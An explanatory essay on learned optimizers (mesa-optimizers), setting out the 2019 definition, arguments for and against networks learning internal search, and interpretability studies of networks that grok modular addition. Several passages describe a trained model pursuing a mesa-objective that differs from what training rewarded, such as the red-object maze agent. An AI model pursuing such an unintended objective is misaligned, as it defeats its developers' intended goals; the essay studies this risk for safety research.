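# Generalizing algorithms and learned optimizers in neural networks

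## What a learned optimizer is, and what it means for a network to generalize

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on a set of examples. People choose the examples and the measure of success, but training finds the procedure the finished network uses to turn an input into an answer, and that procedure can be hard to work out. Sometimes it is a compact rule that also works on inputs that were not in the training examples. In principle, it could also be a search, in which the network produces several options, scores them against an objective and acts on the best. AI safety researchers call a network that does this a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and some of their worries about it do not apply to a compact rule. The two can behave alike, since both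 can give good answers on inputs that training did not cover.

A small example shows how people come to confuse generalization with learned optimization. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 (126 − 113). The network saw 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in training and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. It could not have memorized those answers, because they weren't in its training data. An observer might mistakenly conclude that the network is optimizing for right answers, as if it had adopted the goal of its own training.

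A network can generalize without being an optimizer. A program that returns 13 for 55 + 71 on a 113-hour clock might look the answer up in a stored table of sums. It might add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Or it might score all 113 hours against some standard and return the best one. Success on sums outside the training set rules out a bare table of training examples, but it is equally good evidence for the second and third programs, and only the third optimizes anything. Published work sometimes omits the second kind of program, which is neither a lookup table nor an optimizer. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance paper that gives a short account of learned optimizers, attributes their appeal to a pressure in training toward "optimization algorithms over lookup tables".

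### Memorizing, and two ways of going beyond it

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs were from the desired ones. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats the process. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output with the weights fixed. Only the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, vary during a forward pass. Gradient descent searches by changing the weights, so if the trained network itself searches, that is a separate process that happens during its forward passes.

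A network can reach a low training loss by memorizing, which means storing the training answers in some form and failing on other data. To detect this, researchers hold back part of the data and test the network on it after training. Most people in machine learning use "generalization" to mean good performance on this held-out data.

Doing well on held-out examples is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because they come from the same source as the training examples, and quite different rules can agree on everything that source produces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. A classifier could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller, or by position, since the stars and moons appear in different places in these pictures. All three rules give the same answers on held-out pictures,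 so those pictures can't show which rule a classifier learned. Pictures with objects of random size can at least reveal pixel counting, because that rule fails on them. A standard network trained on the original pictures had learned to use position.

Inputs are out-of-distribution when they are of a kind that the training data did not include. The standard case is longer inputs, such as a sequence of 100 symbols given to a network trained only on sequences of up to 16. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the guarantees of classical statistical learning theory do not apply to such inputs, because the theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

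The gap between the two kinds of success can be very wide. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) plotted the accuracy of several models on ordinary addition as the numbers grew longer. Every model was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on and collapsed beyond them, although the rule for adding does not change with the number of digits. They also examined six remedies from the literature. Many improved accuracy on longer numbers, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. They connect this with a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Define "quus" as an operation that agrees with plus while both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, their answers fit plus and quus equally well. Barman, Naim and Asher conclude that neither held-out accuracy nor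 success under a few chosen shifts is sufficient evidence that a model has acquired the rule. At full strength, the puzzle applies to any finite test of people or machines, so the measured collapse on longer numbers is stronger evidence against these particular models than the puzzle is.

The 113-hour clock is unusual because no such collapse can happen. The network receives each number as one of 113 separate symbols, so it can't be tested on larger numbers, and anyone can check its answers to all 12,769 sums. The example shows only that the network generalizes to held-out data.

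To get an out-of-distribution test from clock arithmetic, one has to vary the task itself. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, did this on a 29-hour clock. Each of their tasks was a formula *ax* + *by* with its own pair of coefficients *a* and *b*, which makes 841 tasks in all. The network never received the coefficients and had to infer them from solved examples in its input. He and his co-authors held back some pairs of numbers *x* and *y*, and separately held back some of the tasks. Depending on how many tasks and how many examples went into training, their six-layer network ended in one of four conditions:

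| | Familiar number pairs only | New number pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar tasks only** | memorizes | generalizes to held-out pairs |
| **New tasks as well** | generalizes to new tasks, but only on pairs from training | generalizes in both respects |

So each kind of generalization occurred without the other. The ability to solve new tasks appeared once training included about 256 tasks, but at exactly 256 it rose during training and then faded.

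Out-of-distribution success does not show that a network searches. Column addition, as taught in school, works for numbers of any length and never compares alternatives. Search does not guarantee out-of-distribution success either, because a program that searches through thousands of plans will choose badly in a new setting if its way of scoring plans suited only the old one.

### The 2019 definition

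The word "mesa-optimizer" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

A system counts as an optimizer only if the search runs inside it. Gradient descent finds an image classifier's weights by searching through a long series of settings, but that search ends before anyone uses the classifier. Hubinger and his co-authors say that such classifiers do not in general perform any optimization themselves.

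An optimizer needs a space of options. *Risks from Learned Optimization* lists possible outputs, policies, plans and strategies as examples. A system that computes a single answer by a set procedure, with no alternatives at any stage, has no such space, however good the answer is.

The system must have *an explicitly represented objective*, meaning that some part of it represents the standard it uses to rank options. In a program written by people, one can usually point to the line of code that does this. This clause is the hardest to apply to a trained network, because the definition doesn't specify what an objective would look like when it is spread over many weights.

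Gradient descent meets all of these conditions, with settings of the weights as its options and the loss as its objective. A planning program that compares routes by length also meets them.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduces terms for the case where training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and the loss or reward it uses to select weights is the *base objective*. Whatever computation the trained network performs is the *learned algorithm*. If the learned algorithm is an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above), and the objective it uses in its search is the *mesa-objective*. The paper says that a learned algorithm "may or may not be a mesa-optimizer", and if it is not one, it has no mesa-objective.

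The search also has to be something that training found. The strongest chess and Go programs in 2019 combined a trained network with a tree search that programmers had written. Those programs were optimizers, but the term "mesa-optimizer" is not meant for them. A mesa-optimizer is a network that runs an optimization process. "Risks from Learned Optimization" explicitly rejects the misreading that it is a smaller agent inside the network. Because the definition classifies whole networks, it is unclear how it applies to a network that searches in one part and does something quite different in the rest.

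According to the paper, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it implements, and not on its input-output behavior. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in without optimizing for that. So even a complete, error-free list of the clock network's 12,769 answers could not show whether the network is a mesa-optimizer.

The paper also admits that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'", which, together with the difficulty of interpreting networks, makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. The lack of a definition also hinders automatic verification, because software that proves properties of networks needs a formal statement of what to prove. According to a footnote, the underlying concern is a system that coherently pursues an unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search is enough to make coherent objectives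 likely, but concedes that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient. If so, a network could fail the paper's search-based definition and still be dangerous in the way the paper fears, or satisfy it and be harmless.

### When the two objectives differ

The reason for caring about any of this is that a mesa-optimizer may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective. Training settles on whatever objective happened to yield good results on the training data. Hubinger and his co-authors put the relation in two lines, under the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for its own objective:

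θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy and E for the expected value. In the upper line, training chooses the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the lower line, the network chooses the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the upper line only through the policy, so training does not select between mesa-objectives that lead to equally good behavior on the training data.

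Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door, skillfully seek out the red objects, or wander ineffectively. The second outcome alarms people because the agent's competence has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not. This behavior would be inconclusive evidence of a mesa-optimizer, though, because a fixed rule that steers toward red would also produce it, much as the star-and-moon classifier went by position without searching for anything.

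The other standard illustration is evolution, which selected humans for leaving offspring, yet humans care about food, company and comfort, and sometimes decide against having children. Hubinger and his co-authors offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a mesa-optimizer could arise wherever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word of a text, and not only in agents that move about and collect rewards.

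The 2019 account describes two dangers. A system might optimize strongly without anyone intending it, and go to extremes its designers had not considered. Designers might also accept an optimizer and then find that it has the wrong objective. A learned algorithm that does not optimize might be safer even if its training objective was somewhat wrong, since it might not push that objective to an extreme. The account describes itself as speculative and holds that the systems of its time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

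### Three tools for looking inside

If the definition turns on internal structure, the evidence has to come from there as well. Researchers try to identify circuits, parts of a network that carry out one particular computation, and they rely on three techniques above all:

- A *probe* is a simple model trained to read some piece of information, such as the position of a chess piece, out of a network's activations.
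- *Ablation* means removing or zeroing part of a network to see which abilities suffer.
- *Activation patching*, in the version that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe, overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and records how the output changes.

A probe gives the weakest evidence of the three. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that activations can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. A complex enough probe may even compute the property itself instead of finding it in the activations, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. If a probe can recover the move a chess network will make after its next one, the information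 is in the activations, but researchers have to intervene, by ablation or patching, to show that the network picks its present move because of it.

Interventions can also miss a component that matters, because networks often have a second pathway that does the same job and maintains performance when the component is removed. The circuits that researchers find usually explain only part of a network's behavior. Barez and colleagues put the typical share at 60 to 80 percent of behavioral variance. None of the three techniques detects search directly. A researcher first has to guess which activations might hold candidate answers, or a score for them, and can then test that guess.

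## The argument that compression and varied tasks favor learned optimizers

Looking for search inside a network is laborious, so much of the belief that networks will learn to search rests on an argument about what training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues set out this argument in 2019 and deliberately kept it theoretical. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of their time, and thought that producing it sooner would require an artificial setup.

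They begin with tic-tac-toe, which a network can play perfectly by following a few simple rules, so nothing in the task favors a network that searches. They contrast this with human survival on the savanna, where they think having brains that optimize did help. The argument is about what makes the two cases different.

### Work done in training and work done at run time

Very few of the possible policies for a hard task perform well, so something has to pick out a good one. Hubinger and his co-authors measure this selection in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so singling out one policy among 1,024 takes 10 bits. They hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance in a given environment always takes some minimum number of bits.

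Training can supply those bits by selecting weights that encode a finely tuned policy, or the trained network can supply them each time it chooses an action. For example, a chess program that stores a good reply to every position only has to look up its moves during the game, while one that examines thousands of continuations before each move does much of the work of finding good moves as it plays.

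Neither arrangement is better in general. In 2019, developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which the paper gives as a reason to expect models to use mostly tuned heuristics (rules of thumb) and little search. Go, chess and shogi were the exceptions, because their best programs relied on a hand-written tree search at run time. The paper suggests that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one, given reasonable limits on computation.

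Hubinger and his co-authors attribute the difference to variety. Training has to find heuristics that work in whatever position arises, while a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board. A search can also respond immediately to a position that never came up in training, without waiting for further training to correct the policy.

### The toy model

The paper turns this into a small model. Suppose that an environment consists of N instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits to spend. Let x be the number of bits that the network contributes by searching in each instance, and f(x) the number of training bits needed to produce a network that can search that well. Training spends the remainder, P − f(x), on tuning the policy directly, and has to divide it among the N instances. The search works on one instance at a time, so it contributes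 all of x wherever the network finds itself. If training settles on the x with the highest total per instance, then

x\* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], where f(x) can't exceed P

The paper gives no numbers, so P = 10,000 and f(x) = x² are invented here for illustration. The total is highest at x = N/2, up to a limit of x = 100, where the search uses up the whole training budget.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits from tuning, per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
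|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with ten instances. With a thousand, tuning alone would yield only 10 bits per instance, and the best result comes from putting everything into run-time search. With these numbers, that is the best allocation whenever N is 200 or more.

Hubinger and his co-authors say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", and their footnotes name several. There is a ceiling on x, because a network has limited computation available when it runs. N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. They treat f(x) as independent of N because a search procedure looks much the same in any environment, though they concede that this is only roughly true. It may be quite far from true, because a search must also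 predict where each option leads, and the network has more to learn about that in a more varied environment.

The shape of f also matters. With f(x) = x², the first bits of search take almost nothing to build, so a little search helps at any N. The paper gives a reason to doubt this, which it calls *reachability*. Gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and a search procedure may not help until a large part of it is in place. Suppose that any search at all requires an extra 2,500 bits. In the example, search is then worse than no search at N = 10, equal to it at N = 100, and still much better at N = 1,000, with about 87 bits against 10. A fixed requirement like this means that tasks must be more varied before search helps, but more variety still favors search. Gradient descent might also never find a search procedure, if no path of gradual improvements leads to one.

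### When one rule covers every case

The most important assumption is that every instance requires a completely distinct policy, which is why the formula divides by N. If a single policy serves all the instances, then any tuning done during training helps in every one of them, and the total per instance becomes P − f(x) + x. With the original numbers, the best x is now half a bit, regardless of the number of instances.

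So varied inputs favor search only if they differ in what they require of the network. One rule for addition answers every sum on the 113-hour clock, so in the toy model they all count as a single instance. Many tasks lie in between. General principles help in nearly every chess position, but the best move often depends on details that no general principle settles. The toy model applies, at most, to the part of a task that shared rules don't solve.

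The paper's second argument does not depend on a varied environment. Training methods tend to favor simpler learned algorithms. If good performance requires a very complex policy, this tendency favors a compressed version of that policy. A search is one such version, because the weights only have to encode how to look for the policy rather than the policy itself.

A network trained on a single long, complicated maze could memorize every turn on the way out or learn a general procedure for finding a path through any maze. The list of turns is long, while the general procedure is fairly short. If training selects for short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve all mazes, even though it saw only one. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise has no structure to exploit and is unlikely to benefit from compression.

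The compression argument is a good argument for compact policies, but a compact policy need not be a search. Hubinger and his co-authors describe a policy that uses general features of the task instead of memorizing outputs, and are careful to call a mesa-optimizer "an example of such a policy". Even the maze can be solved by a compact policy that doesn't search. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, possibly after many detours, without ever comparing two routes. That rule is at least as short as one that compares routes.

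Search would not shorten a program for clock arithmetic. To find the sum of 55 and 71 by search, the program would have to score the candidate hours, and scoring 13 as right and 14 as wrong requires something about as complicated as addition. Search shortens a program when recognizing a good answer is much easier than producing one. That is true of many planning problems, but the compression argument does not show that it is true of every task a network might be trained on.

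Later writing has not always kept this qualification. In a passage quoted in Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares an explicit search for a simple objective with "a spread of situationally-activated computations", meaning a large collection of habits that each apply in particular circumstances. He thinks one can probably rule out the collection, insofar as it is a much less compact way to encode the policy. The condition is reasonable, but the comparison omits a single short rule that covers every circumstance, which is more compact than the collection and involves no search. Some of the disagreement arises because Wentworth uses a broader notion of search than most, closer to general problem solving.

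The reverse mistake is to infer that a network will generalize poorly because it doesn't use search. Column addition, for example, uses no search but works on numbers of any length. This mistake is the more dangerous one in a safety assessment, because the assessor would take a finding of "no search" to mean that the system is limited in what it can do in new situations.

### What a search costs to run

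Vendrov's own objection concerns the word "simple". A common measure of a program's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description in some reference language, which ignores running time. The shortest sorting program, for example, is probably one that shuffles the list until it is in order, which is far too slow for long lists. Vendrov grants that if computation were unlimited, the shortest program for a problem would usually be some form of search with a simple objective. He suspects that people expect neural networks to use search because human programmers do select for short programs, which are easier to write and analyze.

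Gradient descent works under different conditions, because a network's designers fix in advance how many steps the network can take, how many operations each step contains and how much memory it has for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits. Any capacity the network uses to generate and score candidates is unavailable for running a better policy directly. Vendrov accepts that training very large networks favors simple solutions in some sense. In the comments under the post, he says these solutions have a low norm, roughly a small overall size, which differs from having a short description. He therefore expects the pressure toward short descriptions to be too weak to make up for the capacity that search uses.

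Hubinger and his co-authors had made a related point in 2019. If a network is penalized for taking long to compute its answer, training will tend to work out useful heuristics in advance and leave less optimization to the network. They expect penalties on description length to favor mesa-optimizers and penalties on computing time to disfavor them. They also speculate that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Under a fixed budget, unlike a penalty, a network gains nothing by finishing early, but in both cases search competes with other uses of the same computation. For the same reason, according to the paper, search should be more likely in networks that can carry intermediate results from one step to the next, because they have longer to finish a computation.

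The two sides also come close to agreeing about human beings, the standard example of learned optimizers. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain's connections only indirectly, and this creates pressure toward compact designs. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, so it lacks this source of pressure. The human case is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it first appears.

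Vendrov's argument does not apply to control processes such as a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. He also allows that search may well appear in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. When a commenter objects that search seems central to what humans can do, he points to AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. He regards it as superhuman and thinks it very likely does not weigh many possible actions before choosing one. He is less sure about the network inside the board-game program AlphaZero when it runs without its tree search, because it was trained to imitate the results of a search.

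None of this is experimental evidence, and Vendrov says that nobody really knows what kinds of programs gradient descent selects in realistic environments. But his argument does mean we can't presume that a short description settles the matter. The answer depends on whether each task has regularities that a fixed procedure can exploit within the network's budget.

### Restricting the task

If varied environments make mesa-optimizers more likely, keeping the training tasks narrow should make them less likely. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest this as a possible precaution. But a general-purpose system might be more useful than a narrow one, so they refer to a proposal for getting general abilities from many specialized systems.

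Drexler (2019) makes this proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes a future in which AI services together cover the whole range of useful tasks, including developing new services, without any single agent that does everything. He thinks narrow systems are safer for a different reason than the one in the toy model. Abilities that a task does not require still use resources, so strong optimization for the task tends to remove them. Just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Drexler expects such optimization to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and when training also penalizes resource use and unwanted side effects.

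This limits what a system can plan about but does not prevent it from planning. Drexler's other example of a narrow system is an efficient path planner, which may well work by comparing paths. A network that learned to do this would be a mesa-optimizer, though its objective would concern only paths. A narrow task can also still involve variety. Chess is a single game with fixed rules, yet it is the paper's main example of a task that rewards search. Even in the single maze, which is about as narrow as a task can be, the compression argument gives some reason to expect a general path-finder.

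Translation is also a harder case than it looks. Drexler notes that translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text and can benefit from extensive world knowledge. Hubinger and his co-authors list human modeling as a separate reason to expect mesa-optimizers. People often act as optimizers, so a network that learns to reason about them may be able to reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. They add that modeling humans might help with any training data that humans produced, even when the task is not explicitly about people.

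Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that agent-like behavior could arise from interactions among services. Developers now commonly train one large model on very broad data and adapt it to many uses, instead of training a separate system for each task. A translation service built this way has had broad training despite its narrow job, so the 2019 suggestion gives little reason to expect that it lacks learned search.

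## How a small network learns modular addition

Modular addition, which is addition on a clock, is a very narrow training task. Partly for that reason, researchers have analyzed the networks that learn it more thoroughly than almost any others. Their interest began with something odd about the timing of the networks' learning.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. One table covered division on a 97-hour clock. The network received a random part of the table and had to supply the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

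The network trained on half of the division table and answered those questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps. Its accuracy then began to climb, but came close to 100 percent only near the millionth step. Power and her co-authors named this *grokking*, meaning a sudden rise in accuracy on held-out data long after the network has fitted the training data perfectly.

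The wait before the network generalized depended on how much of the table it received. For a table of combined reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the entries made the median wait 40 to 50 percent longer when training used 25 to 30 percent of the table. With plenty of data, the delay largely disappeared. Sometimes the network did not generalize at all. For the formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* on the 97-hour clock, it had only memorized its examples by the end of training, even when it received 95 percent of the table.

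Later work showed that the delay also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of a network's weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum to data. A weighted sum cannot perform an internal search, so grokking alone is not evidence of a learned optimizer.

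### The procedure inside the network

Nanda and colleagues studied what the network on the 113-hour clock had learned once it had grokked. The network is a one-layer transformer. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign. An *embedding* turns each of these three symbols into a list of 128 numbers. An *attention* step with four parts, called heads, then carries information from the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. There, 512 neurons process it, each passing on positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. A final set of weights gives every hour from 0 to 112 a score, or *logit*, and the hour with the highest score is the answer.

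Training used about 3,830 of the 12,769 sums and ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through those sums. Nanda and his co-authors also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps enlarging it. They set its strength to 1, which is fairly strong. The network soon got all the training sums right, but it took around 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on the others.

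The procedure they found inside places the hours around a circle and adds angles. It uses an angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k*, the *frequency*, is the number of turns one makes in counting from 0 to 113. For a sum *a* + *b* it goes as follows:

1. The embedding supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention step and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

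   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. The final weights compute a score for every hour *c*:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

(The paper misprints the first product in step 2 as cos(*wa*) cos(*wa*).) The formulas are identities from school trigonometry. The score in step 3 is greatest when *c* is the right answer, because *a* + *b* − *c* is then 0 or 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. Angles wrap around automatically, so no step has to check whether the total has passed 113. The last steps somewhat resemble a search, because they score every possible answer before selecting the highest, and this resemblance needs separate examination.

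Step 2 is the difficult one for a network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and an ordinary layer only forms weighted sums before its neurons act on them. The attention step can multiply because each head scales the information it carries by a factor that also depends on the input. In this network, both the factor and the information vary as waves. Two of the four heads compute the products this way, while the other two mostly amplify the waves. Step 3 is easier because the cosines and sines of *c* are constants that the weights can store.

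A 7-hour clock is small enough to do by hand. Take 3 + 5, which makes 1, and frequency 1, so that *w* is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embeddings are

cos(3*w*) = −0.901, sin(3*w*) = 0.434, cos(5*w*) = −0.223, sin(5*w*) = −0.975

and step 2 gives

cos(8*w*) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623

sin(8*w*) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is the position of hour 1. Step 3 then scores all seven hours. The table also shows the scores at frequency 2 and the totals:

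| Hour *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to make hour 1 score highest, but its neighbors' scores are fairly close. At frequency 2, different hours have the next-highest scores, so adding the two rows increases hour 1's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

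On the 113-hour clock, a single frequency scores the correct hour only slightly above the next-best hours. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 gives the correct hour, 13, a score of 1 and gives hours 5 and 21 a score of 0.998, because eight hours at that frequency come to almost exactly one full turn. The gap is the same at every frequency. Since 113 is prime, any single frequency places the 113 hours at 113 evenly spaced points around the circle, so the second-highest score is always cos(2π/113), or 0.998.

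The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the ratio between two probabilities depends on the difference between their scores. With such a narrow lead, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500 to make 13 just ten times as probable as 5. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Adding frequency 35 separates 13 from hours 5 and 21, which score −0.990 at that frequency. Hours 16 away from the answer score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives them a negative score. If the network's five frequencies all count equally, the right hour gets a total score of 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

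### How well the evidence supports this account

Nanda and his co-authors first decomposed the embedding into sine and cosine waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they called the *key frequencies*. Two combinations of the neurons' outputs should matter for each key frequency, a cosine and a sine, which makes ten in all. The final weights did use almost nothing but ten combinations.

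They then checked whether those ten combinations carried the quantities from step 2. A single wave of the predicted form, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), accounted for between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in each. A weighted sum of the five waves from step 3 accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the final scores, over all 12,769 sums and all 113 candidate answers. The fit was a little looser for individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula at one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's variation.

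The ablations are stronger evidence than the close fit, which could describe something that the network computes but hardly uses. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. When Nanda and his co-authors blocked all ten combinations that the final weights read, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the hours. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70 percent. The leftover 5 percent of variation in the scores therefore seems to be slightly harmful noise rather than a second method of adding.

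Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four frequencies, though not the same ones. The same kind of analysis also worked for clocks with 53 and 109 hours and for two-layer networks. Nanda and his co-authors conclude that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of this procedure if it generalized correctly. But the fit varied, and in a network trained on 80 percent of the table, the predicted waves explained only 64 percent of the variation in the scores.

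### What happens before the jump

After identifying the circuit, Nanda and his co-authors tracked its growth during training with two measures. The first is the loss when the scores keep only the key frequencies, which shows how well the circuit already works. The second is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network could do by memorization alone. Together, these measures divide the run into three phases.

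- *Memorization* lasts until about epoch 1,400. The network fits the training sums without the key frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* lasts until about epoch 9,400. The circuit improves steadily and the training answers come to depend on it, while accuracy on held-out sums stays low.
- *Cleanup* lasts until about epoch 14,000. The remains of the memorized answers disappear, and held-out accuracy shoots up.

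So the network has a largely working circuit thousands of epochs before any ordinary test reveals it. Until then, the memorized material still overwhelms the circuit's effect on answers to new sums. The sudden rise in accuracy marks the end of a gradual process. This explanation works only in retrospect, because the measures rely on the key frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and his co-authors say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

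Weight decay appears to drive the change from memorizing to generalizing. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly while the circuit forms and sharply during cleanup. The researchers suggest that memorizing more sums takes more total weight, while the circuit needs the same amount however many sums it answers. The effects of changing the amount of data fit this idea. Networks trained on 60 percent or more of the addition table generalized without delay, while those trained on 10 or 20 percent had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. For addition modulo 53, which has far fewer sums to memorize, no network generalized until weight decay was raised to 5. For addition modulo 401, which has far more, networks generalized without delay.

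This is the 2019 compression argument on a small scale, except that training favors small weights, as Vendrov had suggested, rather than short descriptions.

The evidence on whether grokking requires such a pressure is mixed. The one-layer networks of Nanda and his co-authors never grokked without weight decay or some other restraint, and the measures suggest that the circuit never began to form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked as a substitute at moderate rates, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. However, the million-step run on the division table grokked without weight decay. Power and colleagues had left it out to show how late generalization can start, though they also found that adding it more than halved the data required compared with most alternatives. Nanda and his co-authors suspect that brief instabilities in training can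 play the same role when there is no weight decay.

The trained network's success on held-out sums is still in-distribution generalization. Those sums come from the same finite table as the training sums and combine the same symbols, each of which appears in about 34 training sums in each position. The trigonometric identities hold for any modulus, but the weights contain sines and cosines only for these 113 symbols.

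### A second way to add on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn this procedure, which they call the Clock algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on a 59-hour clock: an ordinary one, and one whose attention they held constant so it could not supply the multiplication in step 2. Both learned the task and arranged the hours in circles, but the network with constant attention added them differently.

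The method can be pictured on a clock face. The pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 12 and 5 all add up to 5 on a 12-hour clock. If a straight line joins the numbers in each pair, the midpoints of those three lines all lie on a single line through the center of the clock. Every other answer has its own line through the center, so a network can work out the sum from the midpoint. Finding a midpoint takes only an average, with no multiplication. Zhong et al. call this the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints for each answer occupy two opposite slices of the disk.

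The midpoints for one answer can fall on either side of the center, so the network has to treat opposite points alike. Absolute values do that, and two neurons can produce one between them, since one responds to positive inputs and the other to the same inputs with the sign reversed. The score for an hour *c* then comes out as approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor weakens that score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the center, where all the lines meet. On the 7-hour clock at frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The Clock algorithm scores that answer 1 each time, while the Pizza algorithm scores it 1, 0.62 and 0.22, respectively.

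Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two apart. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the numbers in the network with constant attention, but not in the ordinary transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. Since even the wrong formula fit this well, a moderately good fit is weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

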